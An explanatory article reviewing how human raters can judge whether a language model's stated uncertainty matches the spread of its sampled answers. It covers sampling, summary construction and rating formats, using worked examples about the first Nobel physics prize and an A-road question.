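# Human studies of whether an AI's stated uncertainty matches its answer distribution

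## What raters are asked to compare

Large language models often give different answers when asked the same question more than once. A model can also state how unsure it is, using a percentage, a hedging word such as "probably", or a longer description of the possible answers. Researchers call this stated uncertainty faithful when it matches the spread of the model's answers. A few studies have asked people to judge all or part of that match. In the fullest version of the task, a rater reads a question, a set of the model's answers, and one or more statements of uncertainty, then judges how well each statement describes the set.

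### Where the spread of answers comes from

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. One early draw can decide which name or date the rest of the answer is about, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls the draws. At temperature 1, they follow the model's probabilities exactly, and lower values favour the likelier tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which produces a single repeatable answer called the greedy answer.

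The answer distribution is the set of answers the model would give if asked the same question many times, along with how often it would give each. It depends on the model's settings, and lowering the temperature narrows it. Raters can see only a finite sample of the distribution, and a small sample can miss some answers. An answer the model gives one time in ten has a 48% chance of being missed in seven draws and a 35% chance of being missed in ten.

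A study also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) counts two answers as agreeing unless they contradict each other. If the question is when Barack Obama was born, "1961" agrees with "August 4, 1961", while "1962" contradicts both. A stricter rule, under which each answer must imply the other, would treat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as a disagreement about his birthplace. Models often add detail of this kind, so the stricter rule would make them look less certain than they are.

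### Three ways to state uncertainty

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Apple, illustrates ways to state uncertainty with the question "What is the main city of France?" Of seven sampled answers, five name Paris, one Marseille and one Toulouse. A percentage attaches a number to one answer, as in "the capital of France is Paris, 75%." A hedging word expresses confidence in one answer without a number, as in "I'm very sure that the capital of France is Paris." A summary describes the whole distribution of answers in one text. The paper's example gives Paris 75% confidence, mentions that it is the capital and a commercial hub, and adds Toulouse and Marseille as possibilities.

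These forms give a rater different work. Checking the percentage is mostly counting, since five answers in seven is 71%, close to the stated 75%. To check "very sure", the rater must first decide what share of answers those words stand for, and people differ on this. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which compares language models' readings of probability words with human benchmarks, reports that "possible" produced the most variation of any expression tested, and notes that human readings of the word are known to fall into two clusters. The summary takes the most work to check, because the rater has to verify every answer in it, the weight on each and the supporting facts. It also gives information that the other two forms lack, since a reader told only "Paris, 75%" cannot know which answers make up the other 25%.

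In one intermediate form, used in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), the prompt requires a model to list fewer than five candidate answers, always including "None of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. The list covers the alternatives and their weights but leaves little room for supporting detail, because each candidate must be a single entity, a short phrase, or a yes or no.

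### Seven answers about a Nobel Prize

Kirchhof and colleagues give a worked example small enough to check by eye. The question is "Who received the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and the model's seven sampled answers make three distinct claims.

| Answer | How often | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | 4 of 7 | Two answers give only the name; two mention his discovery of X-rays, and one of those adds that the rays now bear his name |
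| Hendrik Antoon Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman | 2 of 7 | One answer gives only the names; one describes their work on how magnetic fields change the light that atoms emit (the Zeeman effect) |
| Henri Becquerel | 1 of 7 | None |

Four candidate summaries go with these answers. They appear here in shortened form, with labels that describe their content.

| Summary | Content | Mismatch with the seven answers |
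|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Röntgen received the prize | No sign of the other candidates; no detail |
| Names summary | Most likely Röntgen, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman, or Becquerel | No detail |
| Detailed summary | The names summary, plus Röntgen's discovery of X-rays and the fact that they bear his name | No mention of the Zeeman effect |
| Flipped summary | Most likely Becquerel, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman, or Röntgen | Wrong answer in first place; no detail |

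The example was made to explain an automatic score, so no human ratings of these four texts exist. The obvious ranking puts the detailed summary first and the names summary second. Reasonable people could disagree about the order of the other two, because the greedy answer names the right man but leaves out the doubt, while the flipped summary includes the doubt in the wrong place.

### What a faithful summary must get right

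Kirchhof and colleagues' account of an ideal summary amounts to four requirements. The summary must include every answer the model gives and add no others. In the French example, a remark that Orléans was once the capital would be unfaithful if no sampled answer contained it, whether or not it is true. The summary must also convey the relative likelihoods correctly, presenting the most frequent answer as the most likely, and keep the answers' details.

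There is a formal version of this. Write $A^{(1:N)}$ for the $N$ sampled answers, $S$ for the summary and $B$ for one further answer from the same model to the same question. A summary is ideal if

$$I\{A^{(1:N)};B\} = I\{S;B\},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The paper proves this equivalent to $p(B \mid A^{(1:N)}) = p(B \mid S)$. In other words, someone who has read only the summary should predict the model's next answer exactly as someone who has read all the sampled answers would. (The SelfReflect score, an automatic distance between a summary and a set of sampled answers, estimates how far a summary falls short of this.)

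In the Nobel example, if you had read the seven answers, you would expect the eighth to name Röntgen a little more than half the time, and Becquerel would not surprise you. If you had read only the greedy answer, you would expect Röntgen every time, while the flipped summary would lead you to predict Becquerel. Details also matter, because the next answer is a whole sentence and may well mention X-rays.

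Taken literally, the standard is too strict for practical use. When Kirchhof and colleagues had another language model write good summaries for their tests, they let it skip any possibility that appeared only once, to keep the text short. Under that rule, a good summary of the Nobel answers could omit Becquerel. The standard is also too lenient about length. Pasting fifty sampled answers end to end would probably get an excellent score but be useless to a reader, so the paper recommends reporting length separately. Raters asked to pick the "best" summary need to know how much weight to give brevity, or each will decide for themselves.

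Wrongly added answers are a common failure. Kirchhof and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5 72B Instruct reason about the possible answers to each question and then summarise them without seeing its own sampled answers. On 36% of the questions, the summary offered several answers although the sampled ones all agreed. Both gave a single answer on 18% and several on 39%, and on the remaining 7% the summary gave one answer although the samples varied. The summaries therefore hedged on about two thirds of the questions where the samples agreed and about 85% of those where they varied, so hedging is a weak sign that the model's answers vary. A language model, not human raters, sorted the questions into these categories.

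### Faithful and false

Röntgen did receive the first physics prize, in 1901. Suppose the counts had been reversed, with four answers for Becquerel, two for Lorentz and Zeeman, and one for Röntgen. The flipped summary would then fit the answers better than any of the other three, even though its leading answer is false (Becquerel received his Nobel Prize in 1903). The same summary can therefore be faithful or unfaithful, depending on the answers it is compared with.

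Faithfulness compares a model's stated confidence with the spread of its own answers, while calibration, the more familiar standard, compares it with the truth. If a model is calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such a model would be close to faithful on the Nobel question, where four in seven is 57%, and far off on any question where its answers never vary. Checking calibration takes many questions and an answer key, but a rater can judge faithfulness one question at a time and needs only the sampled answers.

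A faithful model can still state falsehoods confidently, but Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give two arguments for wanting faithfulness anyway. The first is a thought experiment in which a model learns from conspiracy forums and repeats a particular falsehood every time anyone asks. Calibration would require the model to hedge that claim heavily, which would misreport how consistently the model makes it. The second argument is practical and seems stronger. A model that cannot tell its true answers from its false ones cannot hedge the right ones, but it can in principle report its own consistency.

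A model can faithfully express confidence in a wrong answer, a drawback that Yona and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper. They still count such an error as a hallucination, and only more knowledge will remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues expect that as larger models approximate their training data better, faithful summaries will also become better guides to the truth, but their experiments don't test this.

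With the original seven answers, a rater who ignored them and relied on school physics would still prefer the names summary to the flipped one. The rating would look right, so researchers couldn't tell that the rater had judged truth instead of faithfulness. They can separate the two only with questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), researchers usually evaluate uncertainty measures by how well they predict whether an answer is correct, so a good result on such a test isn't evidence of faithfulness. Papers also define faithfulness differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between stated confidence and the model's own confidence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), "faithfulness" concerns how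 surprised a reader would be on learning the truth, which is much closer to calibration.

### What "believes" means

Papers on this subject often mention what a model believes or deems possible. Kirchhof and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use such phrases as shorthand for the answers a model could give if sampled several times, so the phrases don't imply inner conviction. For example, "The model believes it was Röntgen" means that it would usually answer "Röntgen" if asked repeatedly.

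Whether a model's wording counts as faithful depends on how its confidence is estimated. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimation methods to the same pieces of written reasoning and got diverging results on how faithful the wording was. There may be no single quantity inside the model for a statement to match. A rater who compares a statement with sampled answers is using one estimate of the model's confidence, and a different estimate could support a different verdict.

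### Why ask people

Software can count answers and do much of the rest of the comparison, if imperfectly. But the automatic measures rely on language models, so people have to check them. Yona, Aharoni and Geva, for example, used a model to decide which sampled answers contradicted a given claim. They then compared the resulting confidence scores with scores from their own hand labels on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.97.

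The other reason is that people are the intended readers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models need to signal their confidence for people to work well with them, and that most research on language models overlooks the nuances of how humans communicate uncertainty. A summary could satisfy a formula and still give readers the wrong idea of what the model would answer, which only readers can reveal.

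Direct evidence on how well people make this comparison seems to come from only one experiment, in the SelfReflect paper. Paid raters chose between pairs of summaries for 200 trivia questions, and all the sampled answers came from a single model. Other human data cover only parts of the task. The hand labels just mentioned, which the researchers wrote themselves, concern agreement between answers. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), crowd workers rated how confident an answer sounded on a scale from 0 to 100 and were told to ignore whether it was correct. They judged the wording of one answer at a time, with no set of sampled answers to compare it with.

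## Choosing the questions, the sampled answers and the summaries

A question that a model always answers the same way cannot test whether a summary conveys likelihoods because, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out, the greedy answer is already the best possible summary. By their count, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct gave the same answer every time for 85% of questions from TriviaQA (a trivia collection), 48% from Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google) and 18% from SimpleQA (short factual questions that models find hard). On TriviaQA, the share ranged from 15% for the smallest Qwen model to 93% for the largest Gemma model, so questions that suit one model may be useless for another.

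Questions whose sampled answers vary too much are no more useful. Asked for the founding date of Valdivia, a municipality in Colombia, Qwen2.5 72B gave ten different dates in ten answers. No date was more frequent than the others, so a summary again has no relative frequencies to get right. It is also unclear whether a good summary should list every candidate or give a rough category with a statement that the model can't narrow it down. Kirchhof and colleagues deliberately leave that choice open.

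The useful questions lie in between. When asked which A-road passes through Preston and Harrogate, the same model answered "the A65" seven times and "the A59", which is correct, three times. A rater can check whether a summary of those answers gives each the right weight.

Questions like this can be scarce. Kirchhof and colleagues started from 3,000 questions to test their automatic score. The percentages they report are consistent with only 191 pairs of summaries that test likelihoods: 121 from Natural Questions, 51 from TriviaQA and 19 from SimpleQA. SimpleQA supplied the fewest even though models' answers vary most on it, perhaps because the answers often scatter as the Valdivia dates do. At that rate, getting 200 usable questions would take about 3,000 candidates.

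Sorting the candidate questions takes more answers than raters will see. If researchers pick questions because ten answers split seven to three, some of those splits will be flukes. It is safer to draw 50 or 100 answers per question, sort the questions by spread, and then decide what to display. More than 100 is probably unnecessary. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the first ten answers told them most about the distribution and that each further ten added little well before the hundredth.

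Spread in the sampled answers can also come from a question that has several right answers. McCabe and colleagues had a language model write 131 such questions, like "Name a continent on Earth", which has seven right answers. A summary such as "most likely Asia, but it could also be Europe" might match the sampled answers perfectly but would still be odd to tell a reader, because it expresses doubt where there is none. Researchers should keep these questions separate from the rest. The number of right answers correlated only weakly with the number of different answers GPT-4o-mini gave, so researchers can't use it to predict the spread.

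### How many answers to show

Small samples miss rare answers and distort the shares of common ones. If an answer has probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$, and the standard error of its observed share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

| Answers shown | Chance that a 10% answer is absent | Standard error of a true 70% share | Chance that a 60/40 split shows the right majority |
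|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 14 points | 63% |
| 20 | 12% | 10 points | 76% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6 points | 90% |

The last column is the most worrying for a study of likelihoods. With ten draws from a 60/40 split, there is a 20% chance of a tie and a 17% chance that the less likely answer comes up more often.

Still, research that measures uncertainty by sampling usually draws ten answers, according to McCabe and colleagues. They show why ten can be too few with a simple model in which the second most common answer is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. With five possible answers, ten draws miss one on average. In their experiments, the usual measure of spread was also lower with ten answers than a reference value based on 100.

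Fifty answers would give each rater too much to read. Greedy answers in Kirchhof and colleagues' tests averaged 105 characters. At that length, ten answers make a long paragraph, while fifty come to nearly 900 words, which the rater would have to read before looking at any summary.

How much the sampling error matters depends on the study's purpose. If researchers want to know whether people can match a summary to a set of answers, ten answers are enough, because the researchers can treat those ten as the full distribution. If they want to know whether the model describes itself faithfully, a summary that correctly reports a 60/40 split may look wrong because the ten sampled answers happen to split differently. Averaging over many questions evens out errors in the shares, which can be too high or too low, but it doesn't correct for answers missing from the sample, which always make the model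 look more certain than it is.

Sampling error can also favour one kind of summary over another. In the SelfReflect user study, a second model wrote the good summaries after seeing the sampled answers, while the greedy answers and the chain-of-thought summaries (written after reasoning about possible answers) came from a model that had not seen them. A summary written from the displayed answers will also reflect any differences between that sample and the full distribution that arose by chance. Researchers could remove this advantage by basing the summaries on one batch of answers and showing raters another. Alternatively, they could draw 100 answers, base the summary on all of them, and display ten that match the overall proportions.

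### Listing the answers or counting them

Grouping the answers means raters don't have to read each one. A display such as "A65, 35 times; A59, 15 times" takes seconds to read and covers fifty answers. But raters no longer see the supporting details, and somebody else has already decided which answers are the same.

Software makes mistakes when it decides which sampled answers are the same. McCabe and colleagues compared their grouping method with one human annotator. The two agreed on 85% of answer pairs where the annotator saw several distinct answers, and on 89% where the annotator saw only one. Every disagreement in the second case is a false split, which would make the model look uncertain to raters when its answers all agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues' grouping prompt also causes false splits, because it demands at least two groups even when a question has a single answer. They did the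 counting in code rather than with the language model, and found this more accurate. A person should check the groups before raters see them.

Raters who see a plain list of answers have to do the counting themselves. Studies generally find that people judge frequencies well, and *The role of duration and frequency of occurrence in perceived pitch structure* describes them as extremely accurate for lists of words or pictures, with some exceptions. When people do err, their estimates tend to be too close to the middle. In *The Impact of Attention on Judgments of Frequency and Duration*, participants gave an average estimate of 3.2 times for items they had seen twice, and their estimates were too low for items they had seen eight times. Participants in *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory* estimated a true share of 67% as 61%. In *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate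 covariation judgment and related decision*, people chose how many cases to look at, typically about 20, and later recalled the proportions as more equal than they had been. They also made more moderate judgements than people who received the frequencies as a description.

These are judgements of what people had seen earlier, whereas a rater has the list on the screen and can count, so the error should be smaller. But a rater who skims ten sentences is also relying on an impression. If seven to three feels more like six to four, "either the A65 or the A59" will seem better than it is. The SelfReflect user study showed a list of ten, so there is no direct evidence on whether counts would change the ratings. I suspect the best layout for short factual answers would show all ten in full, sorted into groups, with a count next to each.

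### Writing summaries of known quality

Researchers need summaries of known quality to test whether raters judge well. Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, write most of theirs, with a separate prompt for each quality grade.

Gemini writes a good summary from the sampled answers, with instructions to mention the main possibilities and to mark the more frequent ones with phrases like "most likely" and "could also be". The summary has to read like one more answer from the same model, so Gemini must reuse the original wording and avoid openings such as "The answers include". It must also not correct factual errors.

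To make a bad summary, Gemini changes a few key facts in the good one and keeps the structure and other words the same. To make an almost-good summary, it cuts the good one down to the main possibility and removes details, so the result is faithful but leaves out part of the distribution.

Both prompts contain the good summary but not the sampled answers, so a bad summary can match an answer the model gave. For example, if Gemini is told to change a key fact in "The A65 passes through both Preston and Harrogate", it could easily pick the A59, which the model gave three times in ten. Someone has to compare each bad summary with the list of sampled answers.

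The recipe lets Gemini skip any possibility that occurs only once, so what counts as "good" depends on the sample size. One occurrence is 2% of the fifty answers that Kirchhof and colleagues used to test their score, but 10% of the ten that human raters saw. An answer with a true probability of 10% turns up once or not at all in 74% of samples of ten, but in only 3% of samples of fifty. A rater who marks a summary down for omitting such an answer is correct by the formal standard, even though the recipe allows the omission.

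Answers that occur once also help estimate what the sample missed. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) describes a classic estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, of the chance that the next answer will be new: the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number drawn. The paper also proposes a more accurate method for small samples. In the Nobel example, only Becquerel occurs once in seven answers, so the estimate is 14%. If three answers in ten occur once, a summary that skips them leaves out 30% of the sample and doesn't show that the next answer has an estimated 30% chance of being new. Each Valdivia date occurs once, so the estimate is 100%, and the rule would let Gemini leave out every date.

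A better rule would set the cut-off as a share of a large sample, say 5% of 100 answers, and require a phrase like "or something else" when the skipped answers together make up a large share of the sample. Raters need to know which rule is used.

### Pairs that differ in one fault

A good summary differs from a bad one in several ways, so it is unclear which difference led a rater to prefer the good one. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore also made pairs that differ in only one respect. To make them, Gemini groups the sampled answers, code computes each group's share, and Gemini fits the results into a fixed sentence pattern. For the A-road answers, the patterns give roughly these texts.

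| Version | Text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | It is most likely that the A65 passes through both (70% sure), but it could also be the A59 (30% sure) | Nothing |
| Words | It is most likely that the A65 passes through both, but it could also be the A59 | Exact shares |
| Joined by "or" | Either the A65 or the A59 passes through both | All likelihoods |
| Majority answer | The A65 passes through both | The other answer |

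Comparing the version in words with the majority answer tests whether a rater notices a missing possibility. Comparing either of the first two versions with the one joined by "or" tests whether the rater cares about likelihoods. A separate pair tests for details by comparing a detailed summary with a shortened one, such as "Uruguay hosted and won the inaugural FIFA World Cup in 1930" with and without the year. The shortening uses the prompt for almost-good summaries, which also removes alternative answers, so this pair isolates details only when the detailed summary names a single answer.

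The version joined by "or" is not fully neutral, because Kirchhof and colleagues sort the options by frequency before joining them, and a reader may well take the first option as the most likely one. Shuffling the options would fix this.

The set lacks two useful pairs. One would swap the likelihoods of the two answers, as the flipped Nobel summary does, to give "most likely the A59, but it could also be the A65". This version uses the same words as the correct one, so only the likelihoods can explain a preference.

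The other would add an unsupported possibility. All the faults in the table are omissions, but needless hedging was more common than omission when Qwen2.5 72B summarised its own answers. Asked for the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, it answered 1988 all ten times, but its chain-of-thought summary added that 1986 was possible. Comparing that summary with a plain "1988" would test whether raters penalise invented doubt, which is a good reason to keep some questions that drew only one answer.

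### Length, style and what raters already know

In most of these pairs the better summary is also longer, because an almost-good summary is a shortened good summary, and the majority answer is shorter than any text that names the alternatives. A rater who always picked the longer text would do very well without reading the sampled answers. The summaries that models write also differ in length. For Phi-4, the Microsoft model in the user study, greedy answers averaged 125 characters and chain-of-thought summaries averaged 282.

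It makes more sense to include pairs in which the better summary is shorter, or both are the same length, than to cut every summary to one length. Cutting would remove some of the content that raters are supposed to judge. In the Miyajima pair the worse summary is longer, and in the swapped A-road pair the lengths are equal. Researchers can then check whether raters do worse when the better summary is shorter.

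Style can also reveal how a summary was produced. A greedy answer looks like the sampled answers, while chain-of-thought summaries often contain traces of an argument. One includes the "prominence" of the University of Puerto Rico's Río Piedras campus as one reason to favour it as a politician's former workplace, but none of the sampled answers give that reason. Some raters will find this persuasive and others will find it wordy. Kirchhof and colleagues' instruction to reuse the original wording reduces such differences for the summaries Gemini writes, and the fixed sentence patterns reduce them further. Researchers could have one writer put all the summaries into a common style, but they would have to check that the rewriting had not changed the options, weights or details.

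The rater's own knowledge of the answer is the hardest confound to remove. Comparing good and bad summaries helps little, because changing a key fact usually makes a summary false as well as unfaithful to the sampled answers. Kirchhof and colleagues have the same problem when they use language models as judges. They take the judges' consistent preference for good summaries over bad ones as a sign that world knowledge did not affect the scores, but a judge relying on world knowledge would tend to prefer the good summaries too.

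A study therefore needs enough questions with a wrong majority answer to analyse them separately. The majority answer to the A-road question is wrong, for example, and a rater who knows that the road is the A59 may prefer the swapped summary. Obscure questions also help, since few raters will know the answers. Researchers can also ask raters after each judgement whether they already knew the answer.

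A more drastic control is to replace the real names with invented ones, consistently in the question, the sampled answers and the summaries. The count of each answer stays the same, and no rater can know which answer is correct. However, the raters then judge edited material, and they may read a list of made-up roads less carefully than a list of real ones.

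## Ways of asking for the judgement

Once researchers have the questions, sampled answers and summaries, they must decide what a rater does with them. There are five main options.

| Format | What the rater sees | What the rater does | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The question, the sampled answers and two summaries | Picks the better summary | Share of raters who prefer each summary |
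| Scale | The question, the sampled answers and one summary | Gives a score, say from 1 to 5 | Average score |
| Fault list | The question, the sampled answers and one summary | Ticks each fault the summary has | How often each fault occurs |
| Estimation | The question and one summary, but no sampled answers | Estimates how often the model gives each answer | Distance between estimated and true shares |
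| Writing | The question and the sampled answers, but no summary | Writes a summary | None until a person or program scores the text |

The SelfReflect paper covers only choice and writing. For the other three ways of asking, the closest evidence comes from tasks in which people judged summaries of opinions or predicted a model's answers.

### Choosing the better of two summaries

Kirchhof and colleagues used this format in their user study, asking raters which of two summaries better summarised the ten sampled answers. This judgement is easy to make because raters don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means, and seeing the summaries side by side helps them spot a difference of one phrase.

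Comparing summaries in pairs takes many judgements. Four summaries make six pairs, so 200 questions with five raters per pair require 6,000 choices. The results are also relative, because a summary that beats three poor ones may still be poor. If both summaries are equally faithful, a forced choice produces split votes that look like disagreement. An "equally good" button would help, though some raters will use it to avoid thinking.

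A more serious problem is that "best" leaves each rater to decide which faults matter most. In the Nobel example, the greedy answer omits two of the three answers, while the flipped summary gives all three in the wrong order. Suppose a rater takes off $m$ points for each missing answer and $w$ points for a wrong order. The greedy answer loses $2m$ and the flipped summary loses $w$, so the rater prefers the greedy answer if $w > 2m$ and the flipped summary if $w < 2m$. The question doesn't fix the ratio of $w$ to $m$, so five careful raters could split three to two, and the researchers couldn't tell that split from one caused by carelessness.

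Worked examples in the instructions can teach raters how much weight to give one fault relative to another, but only for the faults in the examples. Kirchhof and colleagues gave their raters two such examples. Agreement was still lower on pairs without a deliberately bad summary, possibly because raters weighed faults differently.

The formal standard for a faithful summary concerns predicting the model's next answer, so researchers could ask more precisely which summary would better help someone guess it. Raters could still interpret this question in two ways. The greedy answer is much better for making a single guess, since a guess based on it would be right four times in seven, compared with once in seven for the flipped summary. But the flipped summary may be better if raters consider all the answers and their shares, because only it covers all three answers. The instructions have to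 specify which interpretation raters should use.

### Scoring one summary on a scale

A score doesn't depend on a competing summary, so researchers can compare scores across questions and models. They can also see when every summary for a question is bad, which the choice format doesn't show.

A single score mixes all the faults together, and raters differ in how strict they are. A prompt that Kirchhof and colleagues wrote for an LLM judge shows how arbitrary the numbers can be. It asks for a score from 0 to 10, and its sample judgement gives an 8 to a summary about the first Nobel Prize in physics that gets the most likely answer right but leaves out Lorentz and Zeeman, along with the reason for Röntgen's prize. A human rater who thinks a missing answer is serious could reasonably give it a 5. Scales for human raters therefore need worked examples too, and whoever picks the scores in those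 examples decides how many points are lost for each fault.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the largest human study of a related task, used both ratings and comparisons. In the study, 4,500 people evaluated 750 summaries of public opinion on ten questions, with six people per summary. Each participant first wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including representativeness, and compared it with a second summary on the same qualities.

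Representativeness here meant how well the summary captured the participant's own opinion. Participants didn't have to read the other opinions, which could number in the hundreds, or judge whether the summary reflected the whole spread. Researchers could adapt this by giving each rater one sampled answer and asking how well the summary covers it. If the answers were drawn at random, common ones would carry more weight in the average score. In the Nobel example, the greedy answer would satisfy the four raters in seven who held a Röntgen answer. The flipped summary would satisfy all seven, at least on the names, because it includes every name. So this method can detect missing answers but not wrong likelihoods. It also can't detect an added answer, because no rater would hold it.

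The study also shows a drawback of collecting few ratings from each person. Each participant rated only one summary on its own, so researchers can't tell a strict rater from a bad summary. If each rater scores twenty or thirty summaries, researchers can adjust for strictness by subtracting that rater's average.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also reports that summaries represent minority opinions less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores came from a model trained on the participants' ratings, not from the participants themselves, and the model's scores correlated with those of individual people at only about 0.48.

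### Ticking specific faults

With a fault list, raters answer four narrower questions instead of giving an overall verdict. They mark whether the summary leaves out an answer, adds one, gets the order of likelihood wrong, or leaves out a detail. A careful rater would fill in the list for the four Nobel summaries as follows.

| Summary | Answer missing | Answer added | Order wrong | Detail missing |
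|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Names summary | No | No | No | Yes |
| Detailed summary | No | No | No | Yes |
| Flipped summary | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The greedy answer and the flipped summary now get different entries, and raters who would disagree about which is better can agree on both rows. Researchers who want a single score still have to weigh the faults, but they do so openly and can check whether their conclusions hold under different weights. The format also suits gold items (tasks whose right answer the researchers set in advance), because a researcher who deletes an answer from a summary knows which box the rater should tick.

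The table also shows a weakness, since the names summary and the detailed summary have identical rows even though the detailed one is clearly better. Both leave out the Zeeman effect, so a strict rater ticks "detail missing" for both. Asking raters to count the missing details, or to mark them in the sampled answers, would distinguish the two summaries.

The "order wrong" box is also too coarse. A summary that gives Röntgen 95% has the right order but badly overstates his share, so the list needs another box for stated confidence that is too high or too low. The instructions must also specify whether to tick "answer missing" when a summary omits an answer that occurs only once.

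*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) combines a fault list with scales in its rubric for opinion summarisation, another nearby task. The rater first lists which opinions are missing from the summary and which have no support in the source reviews. The rater then gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 on separate qualities, such as how completely the summary covers the important opinions. This order makes sense because the listed faults give the rater reasons for the scores.

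There is some evidence that people can handle narrow checks of this kind. In *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023), crowdworkers compared one sentence from a summary of Amazon product reviews with one of the reviews, and decided whether the review mostly implied the sentence. Three workers judged each of 1,920 pairs, and individual decisions matched the majority 92% of the time. The workers had passed a qualification test, and the instructions explained how to judge typical borderline cases. For example, a review that praises clean rooms doesn't imply that the room was "clean and bright", since a clean room can be dark.

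The 92% is inflated because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. With three workers and two options, the figure can't fall below 67%. Workers also rejected 11% of the pairs that the majority accepted, but accepted only 6% of those it rejected. If the same happened with sampled answers, raters would overlook support for a claim more often than they imagined it, and would tick "answer added" too often.

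Full decomposition, where raters check each claim in a summary against each sampled answer, would be slow. Ten answers and three claims make thirty checks, most of them trivial. For short factual answers, it should be enough to group the sampled answers and have raters check each group once.

### Estimating the shares from the summary alone

In the estimation format, a reader sees the question and one summary, but not the sampled answers, and estimates how often the model would give each answer if asked many times. The researchers then compare these estimates with the true shares. This is close to the formal standard of faithfulness, and it tests the summary on the people it is meant for. Nobody seems to have tried it on a model's answer distribution, so the estimates in the following example are invented.

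In the Nobel example, the true shares are 57% for Röntgen, 29% for Lorentz and Zeeman, and 14% for Becquerel. Write $p_i$ for the true share of answer $i$ and $r_i$ for the reader's estimate. A simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - r_i|$$

The distance runs from 0, when every estimate is exact, to 1, when the reader expects only answers that the model never gives. A distance of 0.43 means the reader has put 43% of the total on the wrong answers. If a reader of the names summary answers 60/20/20, the differences are 3, 9 and 6 points, which add up to about 17 after rounding, and half of that is about 9 points, or 0.09.

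| Summary | Invented estimate for Röntgen / Lorentz and Zeeman / Becquerel | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Names summary | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.09 |
| Greedy answer | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.43 |
| Flipped summary | 20 / 20 / 60 | 0.46 |

The names summary does far better than the other two, which nearly tie, though that near-tie depends on the invented numbers. If the reader of the flipped summary interprets "most likely" less strongly and answers 40/20/40, the distance drops to 0.26 and the flipped summary does clearly better than the greedy answer. The flipped summary also does better on Kirchhof and colleagues' automatic score, at 92 against 102 (in thousandths, lower is better).

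The choice of distance also matters. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, penalises a reader more when the answers that occur are ones they thought unlikely. The reader of the greedy answer gave 0% to answers that the model produces three times in seven, so their penalty would be infinite, while the reader of the flipped summary would get a finite one. With the estimation format, researchers must still decide how to weigh missing answers against wrong likelihoods, but they decide once, in a formula that anyone can inspect, instead of leaving the decision to each rater.

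Readers don't see the sampled answers, so researchers can calculate the true shares from a hundred or more. This avoids most of the sampling error that comes with showing people only ten answers.

A form that lists the candidate answers can give readers information that the summary left out. If it lists Röntgen, Lorentz and Zeeman, and Becquerel, a reader of the greedy answer learns that there are other candidates and may give them a share. Blank lines, with a final line for "some other answer", are safer. The final line also lets readers record their doubt when a summary names no clear candidates, as might happen with the Valdivia founding dates.

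Each reader should also see only one summary per question, because someone who has read the names summary will still remember Becquerel when they see the greedy answer. Comparing four summaries therefore takes four groups of readers.

Readers also interpret words differently. If a second reader of the names summary answers 80/10/10, the distance is 0.23 instead of 0.09, and the average of the two distances is 0.16. If the researchers average the estimates first, they get 70/15/15 and a distance of 0.14, because some errors cancel. The average distance measures how well the summary informs a single reader, which is usually what matters, while averaging the estimates first shows whether readers as a group are biased in one direction. Putting numerical percentages in the summary should remove much of this variation.

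Finally, asking readers to estimate each name's share of the answers doesn't measure what they expect about details. The detailed summary and the names summary would probably produce similar estimates, so the form needs extra questions, such as how often the model's answer mentions X-rays. The true figure is two in seven, or 29%. The detailed summary links the discovery to Röntgen without any qualification, so its readers may expect X-rays in every Röntgen answer and say 57%. Readers of the names summary might say 0%, so the two summaries could do about equally badly on this question.

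Details are even harder to handle in long answers. According to *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), people can't feasibly list every output they would expect from a model that writes free text. The paper proposes checking instead whether individual pieces of expected information appear in the model's output. The X-ray question is a small version of this check.

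### What prediction tests have found

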